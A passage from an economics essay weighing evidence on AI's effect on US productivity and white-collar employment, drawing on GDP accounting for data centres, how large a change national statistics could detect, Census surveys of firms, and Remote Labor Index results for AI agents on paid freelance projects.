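Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, is more optimistic. In the Financial Times in February 2026, he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and argued that the economy was starting to benefit from its earlier investments in AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman calls the evidence of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Growth has since slowed, which supports Furman's caution, but one year's figure is weak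 evidence against a change that Brynjolfsson expects to last many years.

Data centres complicate the argument because building them raises GDP whether or not anyone finds a good use for AI. GDP rises by less than the amount spent, because imports are subtracted. If an American company buys $100 billion of chips from abroad, investment and imports both rise by $100 billion, so GDP doesn't change. Wages for local electricians and payments for American-made equipment do count. Furman estimates that construction has raised GDP by about 0.3% so far, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom.

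GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and the government's latest revision raised that figure partly because of AI investment. Such growth is a poor measure of what AI does for the firms that use it. Output per hour is a better measure, because the people who build data centres add hours as well as output. It is still imperfect, since more and better equipment raises productivity even outside AI.

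In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had had no impact on their firm's productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three, or about half a percentage point a year. That gain would be worthwhile, but far smaller than the step that advocates of the drop-in worker expect.

### How large a step the statistics could detect

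Suppose quarterly growth in output per hour typically differs from its average by 0.7 percentage points for reasons unrelated to AI. An analyst who knew in advance which quarter to examine could detect a sudden rise of about 1.4%. If the analyst had to search the dozen or more quarters since ChatGPT's release, the rise would have to be about 2%. To cause a rise that large, a product that raised output by 20% overnight would need to reach firms that produce a tenth of the economy's output.

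Gradual changes are even harder to see.

| Change in productivity | Size needed to stand out |
|---|---|
| Jump within one quarter, date known | 1.4% |
| Jump within one quarter, date unknown | About 2% |
| Extra growth spread over one year | About 3% |
| Faster growth for two years | About 2 points a year |
| Faster growth for five years | About 1.5 points a year |

The last three rows are only a guide, because they compare the new period with ten years of earlier data and assume that one quarter's random variation doesn't affect the next. But the half a point a year that executives expect wouldn't be detectable in national data for a very long time, and neither Brynjolfsson nor Furman can win their argument with that data alone. The 2.1% figure makes an economy-wide step of 4% or more during the past year unlikely, but it can't rule out a step of 1%, or a much larger one in a single industry.

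### Missing white-collar jobs

The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would if its pre-pandemic trend had continued, according to a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to hires that firms never made and names AI as a possible cause.

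That is a large loss, and if AI caused it, it would be AI's biggest effect on the economy so far. It is doubtful that AI caused the early part, because in September 2023, five months after the decline began, only 3.7% of firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The narrow question missed many users, but few of them can have had tools good enough to replace an office worker. High interest rates and excessive hiring during the pandemic could better explain the start of the decline. AI could still have prolonged it. Comparing exposed and less exposed occupations month by month would be more informative than looking at the total.

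*AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports a Census survey, conducted between November 2025 and February 2026, that asked firms how AI had affected their total employment in the previous six months. 2.3% said that AI had increased it, 2.0% that AI had reduced it, and 95.7% that AI had made no difference. The answers had been very similar two years earlier. These percentages probably cover only firms that use AI, because the share reporting an effect in the earlier survey was about as large as the share of all firms using AI.

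A manager who decides not to replace someone may not think of this as AI reducing employment, so the survey could miss some of the jobs that Burning Glass counts. The survey also counts firms rather than workers, but larger firms gave much the same answers as small ones, so a few very large firms that stopped hiring are unlikely to account for the whole gap. On present evidence, AI's effect on white-collar jobs has been gradual, and its size is very uncertain.

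### Paid projects that AI can now finish

Capability has improved far faster than any of these economic measures. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid for. Judges decide whether the agent's work is at least as good as a human professional's. At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

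A rise like this can take a tool past the point where it becomes worth using. Suppose a client pays a freelancer $500 for a project. An agent's attempt costs $20, checking it takes $50 of the client's time, and the client hires the freelancer if the agent fails. At a success rate of 2.5%, trying the agent first raises the average cost to about $558. At 41.3%, it lowers the cost to about $364. Trying the agent first saves money once its success rate passes 14%, which the best models did within the past year or so. If clients know about the improvement and can judge the results themselves, use of AI for such projects should now be rising sharply.

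The economy contains much more than freelance projects. A freelancer gets a written brief and delivers a finished product that the client can inspect, whereas an employee may need years of unwritten knowledge and access to private records. An improvement of almost 39 points on the index could therefore affect freelancers greatly but hardly change national productivity. It is also too early to look for the effect of the best score, which Anthropic published on 9 November, nearly six weeks after the end of the quarter covered by the latest productivity figures.
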